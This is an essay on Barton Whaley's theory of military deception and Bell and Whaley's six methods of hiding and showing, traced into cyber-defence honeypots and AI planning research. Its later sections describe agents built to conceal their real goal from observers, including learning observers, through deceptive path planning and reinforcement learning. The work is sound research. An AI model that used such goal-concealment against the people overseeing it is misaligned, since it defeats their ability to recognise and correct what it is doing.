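# Barton Whaley's Theory of Deception and Its Use in Research on Machine Deception

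## What was Whaley's theory of stratagem, and what did his evidence show?

Barton Whaley was an American political scientist who studied deception for about four decades, first in war and then in other fields. His best-known claim is that armies surprise their enemies mainly by deceiving them, and only rarely by keeping a secret. He and the historian J. Bowyer Bell later divided all deception into hiding the real and showing the false. Computer scientists have since used that division to build machines that deceive and to label deception by AI models. CIMSEC's *Practise to Deceive*, a review of his last book, reports his death in 2013 and his closing advice that the United States consider training its deception planners the way Israel does.

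Whaley set out his theory in *Stratagem*, a study he finished at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1969 and reprinted in 2007 with a new introduction. *Stratagem* challenged the leading account of surprise attack, from Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor. Wohlstetter argued that warnings reach the defender but are mixed with so much irrelevant "noise" that only hindsight can sort them. Whaley at first agreed, but when he tried to repeat her study on Hitler's 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union, he concluded instead that the attacker had deliberately misled the defender. He wrote *Stratagem* to find out which explanation fits more battles.

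### Deception and surprise as separate events

Whaley revives the old military word "stratagem" in his title and uses it to mean deception planned to produce surprise. He defines deception and surprise separately, so that neither definition includes the other. Deception is an act intended to mislead a victim, whether or not it works. Surprise is what happens to a victim who did not predict the attack. A general who fails to predict an attack because he misread the situation, without being misled by the enemy, has been surprised but not deceived.

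The separation matters because "deception causes surprise" would be true by definition if "deception" covered only successful tricks. Whaley's definitions allow for counterexamples. Among the large strategic operations he studied, seven involved deception that failed to surprise anyone, and eleven achieved surprise without deception.

### Two objectives and a false one

Whaley's model starts from the work of the British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart, who advised commanders to advance along a line that threatens two places at once, so that the enemy cannot tell which to defend. Liddell Hart called these places alternative objectives. Whaley objected that Liddell Hart and his predecessors had considered only the attacker's point of view. A second objective helps only if the target (the person or army that the deceiver tries to mislead) finds it plausible. From the target's point of view,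 surprise is its own wrong choice among the objectives it perceives, even if it never chooses consciously.

If an attacker has only one plausible objective, the target guesses right every time. If *n* objectives look equally likely, the chance that an unaided guess is wrong is 1 − 1/*n*, which is half for two objectives and two-thirds for three. Adding a second objective therefore raises the chance of a wrong guess by fifty percentage points, adding a third raises it by about seventeen, and adding a fourth by about eight. Whaley gives the example of a planner who goes from three options to nine. The work at least triples, since every option needs its own planning, false messages and dummy camps, but by the formula the chance of a wrong guess rises only from 67 to 89 per cent.

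Too many options also leave the target undecided, and it may then wait or spread its forces to cover everything. The deceiver would rather have it "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong", because the target then moves its troops away from the real attack and explains away the warnings that leak out. Whaley therefore describes a two-step procedure. The planner first makes sure that the target sees at least two plausible objectives, supplying the second if necessary. The planner then feeds the target signals that make a false objective more believable, preferably one that the target already half expects.

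Van Vleet, a US Army major who later extended this work, illustrates the difference in *Tactical Military Deception* (1985) with a duel in which whoever lands the first shot wins. If Blue sets up a dummy that looks more real than Blue does, Red shoots the dummy and loses. If the dummy looks only as real as Blue, Red has an even chance of picking the right target. Blue still has an advantage, but a smaller one, and Red may decide to come closer before firing. Van Vleet takes the distinction from the researchers Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig, who called the first kind of deception misleading and the second ambiguity-increasing. They noted that the first can decay into the second when the target puts off its choice.

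Whaley saw that a target offered only two objectives will most likely settle on the true one if it misses or rejects the false one, the bait. He therefore advised adding a third option as insurance. If the bait fails, two objectives remain, and the target still has a roughly even chance of choosing wrongly. For example, if a target takes the bait four times in five, the deceiver succeeds 80 per cent of the time with two options. A third option turns half of the remaining failures into successes, which raises the figure to 90 per cent. This gain explains why Whaley could recommend a third option while seeing little value in a ninth.

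His main example of insurance is the Allied invasion of Normandy in June 1944, for which the planners used nested deceptions. The outer plan, BODYGUARD, concealed the Allies' overall strategy. Inside it, FORTITUDE I concealed the plan for crossing the Channel, and a follow-up, FORTITUDE II, protected the operation in Normandy itself. If the Germans saw through an outer layer, the inner ones could still mislead them about something that mattered. By Whaley's count, the deceptions suggesting a landing at the Pas-de-Calais, further east along the coast, kept 19 German divisions there until 66 days after the Normandy landing, waiting for the "real" invasion. Only three understrength divisions met the eight that the Allies landed on the first day. He estimates that the whole effort took perhaps 2,000 people, many of them part-time, and some wood, canvas, paint and aluminium scrap.

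Whaley listed five things that the target of an attack can misjudge: whether the attack is coming at all, its time, its place, its strength, and its style, meaning the weapons and tactics used. An attacker can offer false alternatives on any of these. Whaley used this list to answer the naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison, who thought Normandy a merely tactical surprise because the Germans expected an invasion. The Germans were right that an invasion was coming but wrong about its time, place and strength. Across the 108 surprises that Whaley classified this way, targets most often misjudged place (72 per cent), followed by time (66 per cent) and strength (57 per cent). Only a third misjudged the intention to attack.

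In Whaley's account, even a clumsy deceiver puts the target at a disadvantage, because suspicion gives only limited protection. A suspicious target can do four things: ignore the possibility of deception and act on its own reading of the situation, defend everything, guess at random, or panic. All of these are gambles except defending everything, which requires the target to be twice as strong as the enemy if the enemy has two options, three times as strong if it has three, and so on.

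### The 168 operations

Whaley tested the theory on 168 military operations from 1914 to 1968. Sixty-eight were strategic cases, which he believed to be nearly every instance of strategic surprise or deception in sixteen wars. Another 47 were selected tactical examples. The last 53, chosen for contrast, were battles for which he had specific evidence of neither surprise nor deception. He worked entirely from published histories and memoirs. Where he could, he recorded each operation's warnings, ruses, forces and casualties, and how the outcome compared with what the attacker had hoped for.

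Secrecy did badly. Of 61 strategic surprises, Whaley could attribute no more than four mainly to the attacker's security measures; some warning nearly always got through. Deception did well, and the figures that made the study known in intelligence circles come from a seminar that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff sponsored in April 1972. The summary of Whaley's paper that introduces Davis and Grabo's *Deception*, an article by two officials whose office watched for signs of enemy attack, gives deception as a main or significant factor in 82 per cent of strategic surprises and 57 per cent of tactical ones. It also reports that attackers who achieved surprise inflicted 15 casualties for each one they suffered, against 1.7 without surprise. (The summary counts 17 wars where the book lists 16.)

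Both percentages match a table in *Stratagem* that records only how often surprise and deception occurred together. Deception was involved in 49 of 60 strategic surprises and 25 of 44 tactical ones. Calling it a "factor" in those cases implies that it helped cause the surprise, which the counts don't show. Whaley concedes in the book that his tables show that the two coincided, and that the case for a cause rests on the individual histories. Generals who think of deceiving the enemy may simply be better generals, and their skill could explain the surprise.

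The casualty ratio is sensitive to extreme cases too. It averages the ratios of separate battles, so a few mass surrenders can change it greatly. When Whaley removed the most extreme tenth of the cases, the ratio with surprise, 1 to 14.5 (the summary's 15), fell to 1 to 5.3, and the ratio without surprise fell to 1 to 1.1. The difference between them is still large, about fivefold. More relevant to his theory, the trimmed ratio was 1 to 6.3 for surprise with deception and only 1 to 2.0 for surprise without it, though the second figure is based on just 20 battles.

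### How much more often did deception bring surprise?

According to the 1972 summary, Whaley said that deception planning makes the chances of surprise eight times better. We can check this claim against his table of land, amphibious and other operations. The table's combined columns classify 167 of the 168 operations as follows.

| | Surprise | No surprise | Rate of surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| With deception | 76 | 8 | 90% |
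| Without deception | 30 | 53 | 36% |

Surprise occurred about two and a half times as often with deception as without it. Two of the 76 cases belong to Germany's planned invasion of Britain, which never took place, but excluding them barely changes the result. The "eight times" figure in *Stratagem* refers to casualties and comes from dividing 14.5 by 1.7. Perhaps someone applied it to the wrong quantity before it reached the seminar summary.

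Even the ratio of two and a half is uncertain, because it depends on what counts as deception. A later table in the book grades each operation by the number of ruses used, and it lists only 20 surprises with no ruse, while the first table lists 30 without deception. The second count gives a ratio of 3.4. Whaley evidently had trouble deciding how much camouflage or rumour amounts to deception.

The larger problem is how Whaley selected the battles. He says that those with neither surprise nor deception are "grossly under-represented". He included 53, but the wars he studied contained many more. Adding the missing battles would lower the 36 per cent in the bottom row of the table without changing the top row, so their omission makes deception look less effective than it was. With about 235 such battles instead of 53, the ratio actually would reach eight. Nobody knows the true number, so the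 table cannot be used to estimate a rate for warfare in general. Whaley warned readers that his cases are not a statistical sample, and he did not try to treat them as one.

His search method biases the results in the opposite direction. In the 2007 introduction he explains that, about halfway through the research, he began looking closely for deception, "even faint hints" of it, whenever a source reported surprise, and then sought confirmation elsewhere. This rule of thumb is a sensible way to find deceptions, but it skews the table because a deception that fooled nobody did not prompt the same search. Failed deceptions probably also leave fewer traces in memoirs. If he missed twenty of them, the success rate of deception would drop from 90 to 73 per cent and the ratio from two and a half to about two. The rule could also have led him to move some battles from "surprise only" to "surprise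 with deception" on thin evidence.

The two errors bias the result in opposite ways, and the size of each is unknown. The direction of the result is probably still right, since it would take a great many unnoticed failures to bring 90 per cent down to 36, but we don't know how large the effect is.

Some of the book's less quoted tables test the model better, because they show whether *more* deception goes with more surprise. When the attacker threatened a single place, the target correctly anticipated the place of attack in 23 of 49 battles. The figure fell to 8 of 30 with two places threatened, 4 of 26 with three or four, and none of 7 with five or more. This is roughly the decline that the arithmetic of alternative objectives predicts. Feints and diversionary attacks also went with a more favourable balance of forces at the point of the real attack, with little further gain that Whaley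 could see beyond two, as the model also predicts. However, well-documented campaigns such as Normandy will show both more recorded ruses and more recorded surprise, whether or not the two are connected.

Whaley's work has received little outside scrutiny. By his own account in 2007, *Stratagem* had prompted only three substantial analyses and no real attempt to replicate it. William Harris wrote a detailed critique for the RAND Corporation in 1973, but he had also helped with the original research. In 1979 Whaley drafted an enlarged database, DECEPTR, covering 232 battles in 20 wars from 1914 to 1973. Ronald Sherwin analysed 93 strategic deceptions from it in 1982, and Van Vleet used Whaley's data for his tactical study three years later. Both relied on Whaley's coding of the battles, so any bias in his search for deception would carry over into their results. A better test would require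 someone else to collect the battles again, including unremarkable ones, and code them without knowing their outcomes.

### Why deceivers succeed, and what a target can do

Whaley concluded that the deceiver nearly always succeeded, however skilled the target was at deception, and this finding bothered him. The British were the most practised deceivers of the Second World War, but by his estimate they kept some 25 divisions at home for about 18 months against a German invasion that Hitler had already given up. The lack of failed deceptions in his evidence weakens this conclusion more than any other in the book, because it is a claim about how rarely deception fails. He also argued from striking examples and did not measure the targets' skill.

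In ten of Whaley's cases, the target obtained detailed documents about the attacker's plans. The targets believed all five sets that had been planted and dismissed four of the five that had been genuinely lost. Whaley thought their judgment depended on whether the documents fitted what they already expected. Davis and Grabo describe the same weakness among American analysts in 1968, when the Soviet Union announced military exercises as cover for its preparations to invade Czechoslovakia. Earlier announcements of this kind had always been accurate, so many analysts believed these, and some still referred to the "exercises" after the invasion.

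Whaley thought it was useless to tell analysts to be alert without also telling them what to look for. He had noticed that military intelligence analysts work hard to spot dummy tanks and false camps, then remove them from the map to show the real forces. He found no case of anyone plotting the fakes by themselves. But a deceiver places fakes to support a story, so their arrangement is evidence of what the story is. For example, a cluster of dummy landing craft opposite one stretch of coast suggests that the enemy wants attention there and may be going somewhere else. Whaley proposed that analysts look at the camouflage alone, ask whether it forms a pattern that points to an alternative objective, and then check that pattern against rumours and troop movements, which the same deception plan should also have shaped.

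Whaley had no test of this remedy, but he did propose a way to test the theory as a whole that would address many of the problems with the historical evidence. He proposed writing the theory as a computer program that models the decisions of both sides. Writing the program would force him to define terms he had left vague, such as the border between tactical and strategic, and would expose any contradictions. He also proposed playing war games in matched sets, identical except that only one set included deception. The experimenter would decide beforehand which battles involved deception, so the data would include failures as well as successes, along with the missing battles that had neither deception nor surprise. Whaley suggested having real players face a dummy team of deceivers whose goals, decisions and misleading messages were all scripted in advance.

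## What are the six methods in Bell and Whaley's classification?

About ten years after *Stratagem*, Whaley turned from how often deception works to what kinds there are. He and Bell spent the summer of 1979 in Dublin working on this second question as consultants to a firm that held a US government contract to study deception. They wrote two "Dublin Papers", one on the structure of deception and one on how to carry it out. The government then lost interest. After a long, unsuccessful search for another sponsor, Bell and Whaley turned the papers into a popular book, *Cheating* (1982), under the pseudonym J. Barton Bowyer. It was reissued in 1991 as *Cheating and Deception*.

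Whaley also published an article on the classification, "Toward a General Theory of Deception", which Gooch and Perlmutter included in *Military Deception and Strategic Surprise!* (1982). In his introduction to the 1991 reissue of his and Whaley's book, Bell complained that nobody had offered a serious theoretical comment on the classification. *Evaluating Deception Theories for Applicability to Cyber Operations* (Grant and Henderson, 2025) compares five later theories and reports that all of them refer to the six methods.

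Whaley thought that magicians knew more about deception than anyone else, because they alone had worked out how it is done. He and Bell therefore discuss battles alongside card tricks, forged paintings, football plays, frauds and insects. To cover all of these, they define deception as "the advantageous distortion of perceived reality". This definition doesn't require a mind, so it includes chameleons, whose camouflage evolved through natural selection and involves no planning. The definition in *Stratagem*, by contrast, required intent and covered failed attempts, which the new one seems to leave out. Whaley's article stayed closer to the old definition. According to the National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a review of research on human performance, the article used "deception" only for deliberate misleading and called unintentional misleading misrepresentation.

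### Three ways to hide and three ways to show

Bell and Whaley divide deception into hiding the real (dissimulation) and showing the false (simulation). A target recognises a thing by its characteristics, such as its shape, sound or markings. The methods differ in what the deceiver does to those characteristics.

The first three methods hide something real:

- *Masking* makes the real thing go unseen, by concealing its characteristics or blending them into the background. The Soviet Union once moved a noisy submarine from Murmansk to Cuba directly underneath a merchant ship, which hid the sound from American listening devices, at least for a while.
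- *Repackaging* leaves the thing in view but disguises it as something else. When China intervened in the Korean War, it called its corps divisions and its divisions regiments, so that its force looked smaller.
- *Dazzling* confuses a target that already knows the thing is there. In 1944 General Patton's planners could not stop the Germans from noticing that his Third Army was moving north to relieve Bastogne. They sent movement orders to five "Third Armies", only one of which was real.

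The other three show something false:

- *Mimicking* copies one or more characteristics of something real. When an old man in Toronto died, his family preserved his thumb in formaldehyde and went on endorsing his pension cheques with its print. A door-to-door survey of pensioners exposed them in 1979.
- *Inventing* presents something new and false. In the Second World War the British gave a dead body the identity of an officer who had never existed, and let it wash up on the Spanish coast with misleading papers that would reach the Germans.
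- *Decoying* draws attention away by offering the target an alternative. A bird whose nest a predator has found flutters off as if crippled, and the predator follows her.

### How hiding and showing depend on each other

Most real deceptions use several methods together. In October 1914 Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, ordered shipyards to make ten old merchant ships look like battleships, mainly with wood and canvas. The yards gave each ship false turrets and guns, a warship's bow, and funnels that smoked. This was mimicking, since each dummy copied the silhouette of a particular battleship. But an empty merchant ship rides higher in the water than a warship, and a German observer might have noticed, so each dummy carried 9,000 tons of stone. The stone hid a characteristic of the merchant ship, which makes it repackaging by Bell and Whaley's definition.

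Churchill expected the dummy fleet to remain useful even after the Germans discovered it, because they would no longer know which battleships were real. Bell and Whaley see elements of dazzling and decoying in this plan. The dummies also drew torpedoes away from the real fleet. In May 1915 a German submarine sank a liner disguised as the battle cruiser *Tiger*, and its fake turrets floated away, although real ones would have weighed 100 tons.

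Bell and Whaley conclude from cases like this that showing always involves hiding, while hiding almost never involves showing. A dummy battleship fails if the enemy can see the merchant ship underneath, but a submarine hidden in the ocean needs no false submarine elsewhere. In Whaley's article, as the National Research Council summarises it, every deception instead both hides and shows something, and pairing the three methods of hiding with the three methods of showing gives nine types.

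The two positions are closer than they look. An undetected submarine leaves listeners believing that the sea is empty, and Whaley could count that false belief as something shown. But then "showing" no longer requires the deceiver to display anything, and every case of pure concealment has to be paired with some form of simulation. The book's version keeps a useful distinction between pure concealment and simulation, which the nine types blur.

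### Planning a deception

Bell and Whaley's planner starts from the desired result and works backwards. Suppose a general wants to win a battle by making the enemy misjudge where the attack will come. For that, the enemy must believe that an army is approaching on the left. The planner looks for a ruse that could create this illusion and a channel to convey it, in this case the enemy's own eyesight. He then chooses a method, mimicking, and the characteristics needed to carry it out. A single characteristic, dust, is enough here. A captain takes some men to the left and stirs up dust, and an hour later the main force attacks on the right. Bell and Whaley advise using as few characteristics as possible, to save resources.

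The planner also has to decide how the target should regard the illusion. Bell and Whaley list five possibilities: the target may not notice it, or may find it harmless, desirable, unappealing or dangerous. For example, the Greeks wanted the Trojan horse to look desirable, while the large false eyes on some moths' wings look dangerous to birds. The planner cannot control whether the target accepts the illusion.

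John LeHockey, a US Marine Corps major who restated the scheme for the U.S. Naval Institute in 1989, adds a question near the start about what the enemy should *do*. He quotes a lesson that the British planner Dudley Clarke learned in Abyssinia during the Second World War. Clarke's commander wanted the Italians to expect an attack from the south and weaken their forces in the north. The Italians believed the story, but they pulled back in the south and reinforced the north, where the British really meant to attack. LeHockey's last step is feedback, which the planner needs in order to know whether the deception is having the intended effect.

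Whaley's readers disagree about whether he ranked the six methods. The National Research Council gives a single list in decreasing order of effectiveness: masking, repackaging, dazzling, mimicking, inventing, decoying. LeHockey reports separate rankings for hiding and showing, and calls them a hypothesis. The book contains no explicit ranking, but it fits LeHockey's version better. Bell and Whaley turn to dazzling when neither masking nor repackaging will work, and they describe decoying as a fallback for a deceiver whose target already knows that something is going on. Their account doesn't suggest that dazzling, a last resort, works better than successful mimicking. It's safest to read the order as advice on which methods to try first for hiding and which to try first for showing.

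### Are the six methods distinct?

Whaley tested his classification by sorting an exhaustive list of magic tricks, and every trick fitted one of his nine types. The National Research Council called it the only classification of deception that anyone had tested, but doubted whether independent judges would sort the tricks in the same way. This doubt is serious because Whaley's test shows only that he could assign every trick to a type, which is easy if the types are loosely defined. Bell and Whaley also protect the scheme from counterexamples by declaring that anything outside the six methods is a "conceit" and not a true deception. They are probably right that purple hair deceives nobody, but they could use the same rule to dismiss a real seventh method.

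Bell and Whaley's own examples suggest that two judges would often disagree about which method a deception uses. They count a rubber tank as inventing but a hunter's wooden duck as mimicking, though both imitate a familiar kind of object. They class a Q-ship, an armed vessel disguised as a harmless freighter to lure submarines, as repackaging in one chapter and describe it as mimicking in the next. Inventing and mimicking are both forms of showing (simulation), but repackaging is a form of hiding, so judges could disagree even about whether the Q-ship is a case of hiding or showing.

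Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, keep that line but reject the six methods. Their main example is decoying. Whaley counts it as showing the false, but in the research they survey, defenders of computer networks use decoys mostly to hide the real machines. Pawlick and colleagues therefore move decoys to the hiding side. They treat honeypots, which are fake systems meant to attract attackers, as a separate case of showing. (Their summary of Whaley also swaps the two labels, listing masking, repackaging and dazzling under simulation and the other three under dissimulation. The slip doesn't affect their objection, which puts decoying where Whaley put it.)

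The best reply is that a method should be classified by what it shows the target, whatever the deceiver hopes to gain by it. One question in Bell and Whaley's quiz supports this reading. In 1956, Israeli scouts wear Bedouin sandals so that their footprints will look like those of Arab smugglers. The purpose is to hide Israel's interest in the area, but the quiz's answer is mimicking, because the scouts left false "Arab" prints for the Egyptians to find. By the same rule, a fake server that an attacker can see and probe is something shown, even if its owner installed it to protect a real one. And if all showing involves hiding, then hiding something doesn't distinguish a decoy from any other kind of simulation.

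Bell and Whaley don't keep to this rule. They describe a bug that looks like bark and a praying mantis that looks like a stick. They class the bug's disguise as repackaging because the bug wants to be left alone, and the mantis's as mimicking because the mantis wants to catch prey. In this example they classify by purpose, as Pawlick and colleagues do.

Part of the dispute is about the word "decoy". An attacker may know that one of five identical servers is real and the other four are fake, but be unable to tell which is real, much like the Germans with Patton's five armies. Bell and Whaley would presumably call this dazzling, which is a form of hiding, so they would put the case on the same side as Pawlick and colleagues do, under a different name. The objection is stronger for a fake that looks *more* attractive than the real server and draws the attacker to itself. Bell and Whaley would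 call that decoying, and the attacker's attention is then on something false.

The right way of sorting depends on the use. A defender choosing where to spend money needs to know what a fake machine is for. An analyst trying to see through a deception doesn't yet know its purpose and has to start with what is visible, so the rule based on immediate effect is more useful there, if applied consistently.

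Daniel and Herbig's military classification, which separates ambiguity-increasing deception from misleading deception, avoids the problem because it classifies deception by its effect on the target's certainty, regardless of method. A review of 18 deception studies in the Dutch military journal Militaire Spectator lists their scheme and Whaley's as separate methods of deception, but the two describe the same acts in different ways. The review's example of ambiguity is the set of conflicting explanations that Russian authorities spread after the downing of flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, including a Ukrainian missile, a Ukrainian fighter jet and a collision with a CIA satellite. In Bell and Whaley's terms, each explanation is a case of inventing, and the set as a whole is a case of dazzling. Daniel and Herbig's scheme describes the combined effect more directly but doesn't help a planner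 decide how to produce it.

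## How have engineers used the classification to build machines that deceive?

Defenders of computer networks have deceived intruders since 1986, according to *Demystifying Deception Technology* (Fraunholz, Duque Anton and colleagues, 2018). The paper also reports that information security researchers use Bell and Whaley's classification more often than any other.

The best-known tool is the honeypot, which shows the false (simulation) by imitating a real computer. Nobody has a legitimate reason to connect to a honeypot, so its owner can treat every visit as an attack with few false alarms. *OllamaDrama* (2026), which describes a honeypot for measuring attacks on exposed language-model servers, separates honeypots by how much they imitate. A low-interaction honeypot imitates only the basic parts of a service, while a high-interaction one gives the intruder a full system to explore.

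*Deep Down the Rabbit Hole* (Reti, Fraunholz and colleagues, 2021) gives two common techniques for hiding the real (dissimulation). Obfuscation makes code or data needlessly hard to understand. Moving-target defence keeps changing features of the network, such as its addresses, so an intruder's map of it goes out of date. *WiP* (Landsborough, Rowe and colleagues, 2024) compares moving-target defence to a casino dealer reshuffling the cards to defeat card counters, and notes that it need not be deceptive. An intruder who finds that an address has stopped working has lost some information but doesn't necessarily believe anything false.

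### Fake passwords and fake traps

Whaley's arithmetic of alternative objectives applies to honeywords, an idea from Juels and Rivest that Fraunholz and colleagues describe. The defender stores several false passwords next to each user's real one, and a separate system records which is real. A thief who steals the password file then has to guess. If the thief cannot tell 20 passwords apart, the first guess is wrong 95 per cent of the time, and a login with a false password reveals the theft. Unlike Whaley's extra objectives, a false password takes almost no resources, so a defender can use many of them. Making them plausible is harder, since a thief will ignore 19 random strings next to a password made from a pet's name and a birth year.

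Honeypots have the same difficulty. Landsborough and colleagues describe how researchers learned to recognise GasPot, a honeypot that imitates a fuel tank gauge. It kept well-known default values, supported only some of a real gauge's commands, and answered faster than a real gauge. Its line endings also showed that it was running on Linux. Using such clues, the researchers found 17 GasPots on the internet, while a commercial detection tool found nine.

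Defenders can exploit this kind of detection by putting the signs of a honeypot on a real machine, so that cautious intruders leave it alone. As with Bell and Whaley's Q-ship, this disguise could count as either repackaging or mimicking.

Reti and colleagues propose linking decoys. For example, a fake entry in a command history could mention a fake account, whose files mention a fake server. Each reference draws the intruder further from anything valuable. One risk is that an intruder who recognises one decoy can follow its references to others.

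The best evidence that such decoys work on people comes from the Tularosa study, which hired professional security testers to attack a network. The experimenters varied whether the network contained decoys and whether they told the attackers about them. This design is close to the matched war games that Whaley proposed, although it measures contact with decoys rather than surprise. *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (Turner, Guidetti and colleagues, 2025) quotes the study's findings that attackers who did not know about the decoys set off the most decoy alerts, but those who had been warned still engaged with decoys "at high rates". This supports Whaley's view that suspicion alone gives a target limited protection.

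Turner and colleagues add their own formula for predicting whether an attacker will engage with a machine: (*B* − *S*) + *R*(*D* − *E*). Here *B* is the attacker's belief that the machine is worth attacking, *S* is scepticism, *R* is the amount of reconnaissance, *D* is the quality of the deception, and *E* is the attacker's experience with deception. A positive score means the attacker will engage. The values they choose for Tularosa attackers give 0.55 for those who were not warned and 0.25 for those who were. The agreement with Tularosa is only weak support for the formula, because they chose the values after reading the study. They also set *R* as high as 1.7, although their definition limits it to 1. They plan to test the formula on people.

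Their list of deceptive techniques includes dazzling, masking, inventing and repackaging, but they cite neither Bell nor Whaley. The terms seem to have become ordinary vocabulary in the field. *Designing with Deception* (2025), on disguising computer chips to protect them from reverse engineering, divides deception in two in much the same way but uses different names, "cryptic" for concealing an asset and "mimetic" for imitating one.

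Other recent work examines how language models affect deceptive defence. *SoK* (2025) reviews honeypots that use them to imitate a company's servers. *Perry* (2025) presents a tool for testing deceptive defences that reduces the code needed to write one by a factor of 7 to 14. The paper also mentions speculation that AI-based attackers will make such defences critical.

### Routes that conceal their destination

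Researchers in automated planning gave the two-way division a mathematical form. They usually study an agent that has to travel somewhere while an observer tries to work out where. The observer's task is goal recognition, which means inferring an agent's goal from its actions so far. In *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), Masters and Sardina give the example of a convoy taking an important person to one of five places, watched by someone who will send an assassin once the destination is clear.

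Their observer is a program based on the assumption that travellers take efficient routes. For each possible goal, it calculates the shortest distance from the agent's current position to that goal, then subtracts the shortest distance from the start to that goal. The lower the result, the higher the probability it assigns to the goal. Suppose the real goal and a false one are both 10 km from the start. If the agent is now 5 km from the real goal and 7 km from the false one, the results are −5 and −3, so the program rates the real goal as more probable. The route the agent took to its current position does not affect the result.

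Masters and Sardina call a step deceptive if the observer considers some false goal at least as probable as the real one, and truthful otherwise. Every deceptive step hides the real, but it shows the false only if some false goal is strictly more probable than the real one. They took this asymmetry between hiding and showing from Bell and Whaley's book.

An agent in full view eventually reveals its real goal, and Masters and Sardina calculate how close it can get to that goal first. Let *a* be the distance from the start to the real goal, *b* the distance from the start to a false goal, and *c* the distance between the two goals. When the agent is on the shortest route between the goals, the observer finds them equally probable at a distance of (*c* + *a* − *b*)/2 from the real goal. If both goals are 10 km from the start and 8 km apart, this distance is 4 km, and no route can deceive the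 observer any closer to the real goal. If there are several false goals, the limit is the smallest of these distances.

The point where the probabilities balance is a natural first target for the agent before it turns towards its real goal. Masters and Sardina compared four ways of using this point on 50 problems with three extra goals each, set on video game maps. The last two columns of the table give the share of routes that were still deceptive at two stages on the way to the limit.

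| Route | Average cost | Deceptive halfway to the limit | Deceptive just before the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| To the false goal, then the real one | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Straight to the balance point | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| To the balance point, leaning towards the false goal | 245.6 | 72% | 70% |
| To the balance point, avoiding truthful steps | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

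The last method deceives the observer all the way to the balance point with a path only 15 per cent longer than the shortest one, while visiting the false goal makes the path 74 per cent longer. But its perfect score follows from the design, because the planner removes every step that its model of the observer would find truthful, and the same model is then used to score the path. Masters and Sardina acknowledge that their observer is naive and doesn't expect deception. A person who saw the convoy drive through the false destination without stopping would know at once that it was going elsewhere, but the program remains deceived until the balance point.

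### Agents that learn to be ambiguous

*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent uses rewards to learn which actions to take. The paper cites Bell and Whaley for the theory of how to deceive and mentions all six methods, but its agents use only dissimulation. The reward function, the rule that assigns rewards, defines the agent's goal, so the agent has to hide which of several possible reward functions it is following.

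Before setting out, the agent learns how valuable each move is for each possible goal. As it travels, it keeps a running total for each goal of how much value it has lost by not making the best moves for that goal. It assumes the observer judges goals the same way, so each extra unit of lost value makes a goal less probable by a factor of about 2.7. Among the moves that don't take it away from its real goal, the agent picks the one that leaves the observer most uncertain. It also drops false goals that the next move would no longer serve. Without this pruning, it zigzags to keep every goal plausible at once.

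The agent measures uncertainty by Shannon entropy, in bits. For probabilities *p*, entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p*, and it is highest when all goals look equally likely. This is a questionable measure of deception, as an example with three goals shows:

| Observer's beliefs (true goal, false goal, other false goal) | Entropy | Highest false probability minus true |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.58 bits | 0 |
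| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.92 bits | 0.7 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.92 bits | −0.7 |

The plan in the second row is more deceptive than the plan in the first, although entropy ranks it as less deceptive. An observer who guards the most likely goal misses the true one every time under the second plan, but only two times in three under the first. An observer who divides the guards in proportion to its beliefs puts just a tenth of them at the true goal under the second plan, compared with a third under the first. A more serious problem is that entropy is the same for the third plan, in which the agent has given itself away, as for the second, which misleads the observer. Whaley wanted a target that was certain and mistaken, but entropy measures only certainty. Masters and Sardina's score for simulation, in the last column, ranks the three plans correctly for an observer who places guards according to its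 beliefs.

Liu and colleagues evaluated their agents with this score, although the ambiguous agent chooses its moves by entropy. They also tested a second design, which mixes in moves that make little sense for any goal. The tests used grid maps with three or five goals and a version of Pac-Man. An honest agent scored −0.24 on average and the ambiguous agent −0.16. Agents with less and more irrational behaviour scored −0.13 and −0.009 respectively. All the deceptive agents did better than the honest one, but every average is below zero, so the observer on average still judged the true goal more likely than any false one. The most irrational agent sometimes took a route more than four times as long as the shortest one.

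Liu and colleagues then showed partial routes to 69 people and warned them that the agent might be hiding its destination. The participants were less accurate than the program, even when the agent was honest. After a quarter of the route they did little better than chance, and the deceptive agents' destinations generally remained harder to guess than the honest one's. On maps with three goals, however, participants who had seen three-quarters of the route did slightly better against the ambiguous agent than against the honest one, which Liu and colleagues attribute to noise.

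The participants also tended to favour a false goal early in the routes when the agent was honest. Liu and colleagues suggest that the participants suspected a feint. If they did, this supports using ambiguity, because a suspicious observer may discount an obvious move towards a false goal and guess the true one.

### Observers that learn

An observer can also learn the habits of a deceiver that repeats itself. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, using a neural network as the observer. The network sees roughly the first half of each route and guesses which of five goals is the destination. After each journey, it is updated using the full route and the true destination. Over 400 journeys, the 2021 ambiguity method worked well at first and then got worse, because its routes hardly changed.

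Cao and colleagues' agent instead adjusts its behaviour after every journey. After every second journey, it also adjusts the starting point for this learning to anticipate how the observer will change. Throughout, the observer assigned the true goal a lower probability with this agent than with the other agents, though its routes were slightly longer. In another test, pirates chased the agent towards whichever goal the observer thought most likely. They caught every kind of agent more often as the observer learned, but the new agent's capture rate rose most slowly.

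The experiment probably makes the method look more effective than it would be against a real enemy, because after each journey the agent receives the observer's exact probabilities, which a real enemy would be unlikely to reveal. The agent's success may also depend less on anticipating the observer than the proof suggests. The proof that it anticipates the observer relies on a second-order term, but the program drops some of the second-order terms from its updates to save computation.

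The new method also still favours uncertainty to some extent. Its reward rises as the probability of the true goal falls, which favours the plan with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. But a separate penalty lowers that plan's score because it grows as the observer's beliefs move away from equal probabilities. Cao and colleagues say the penalty keeps the observer from becoming "overconfident in any specific outcome (including decoys)". This could be sensible if the observer learns, since a favourite decoy soon becomes a clue, but it discourages the deceiver's best possible result when the observer has only one chance.

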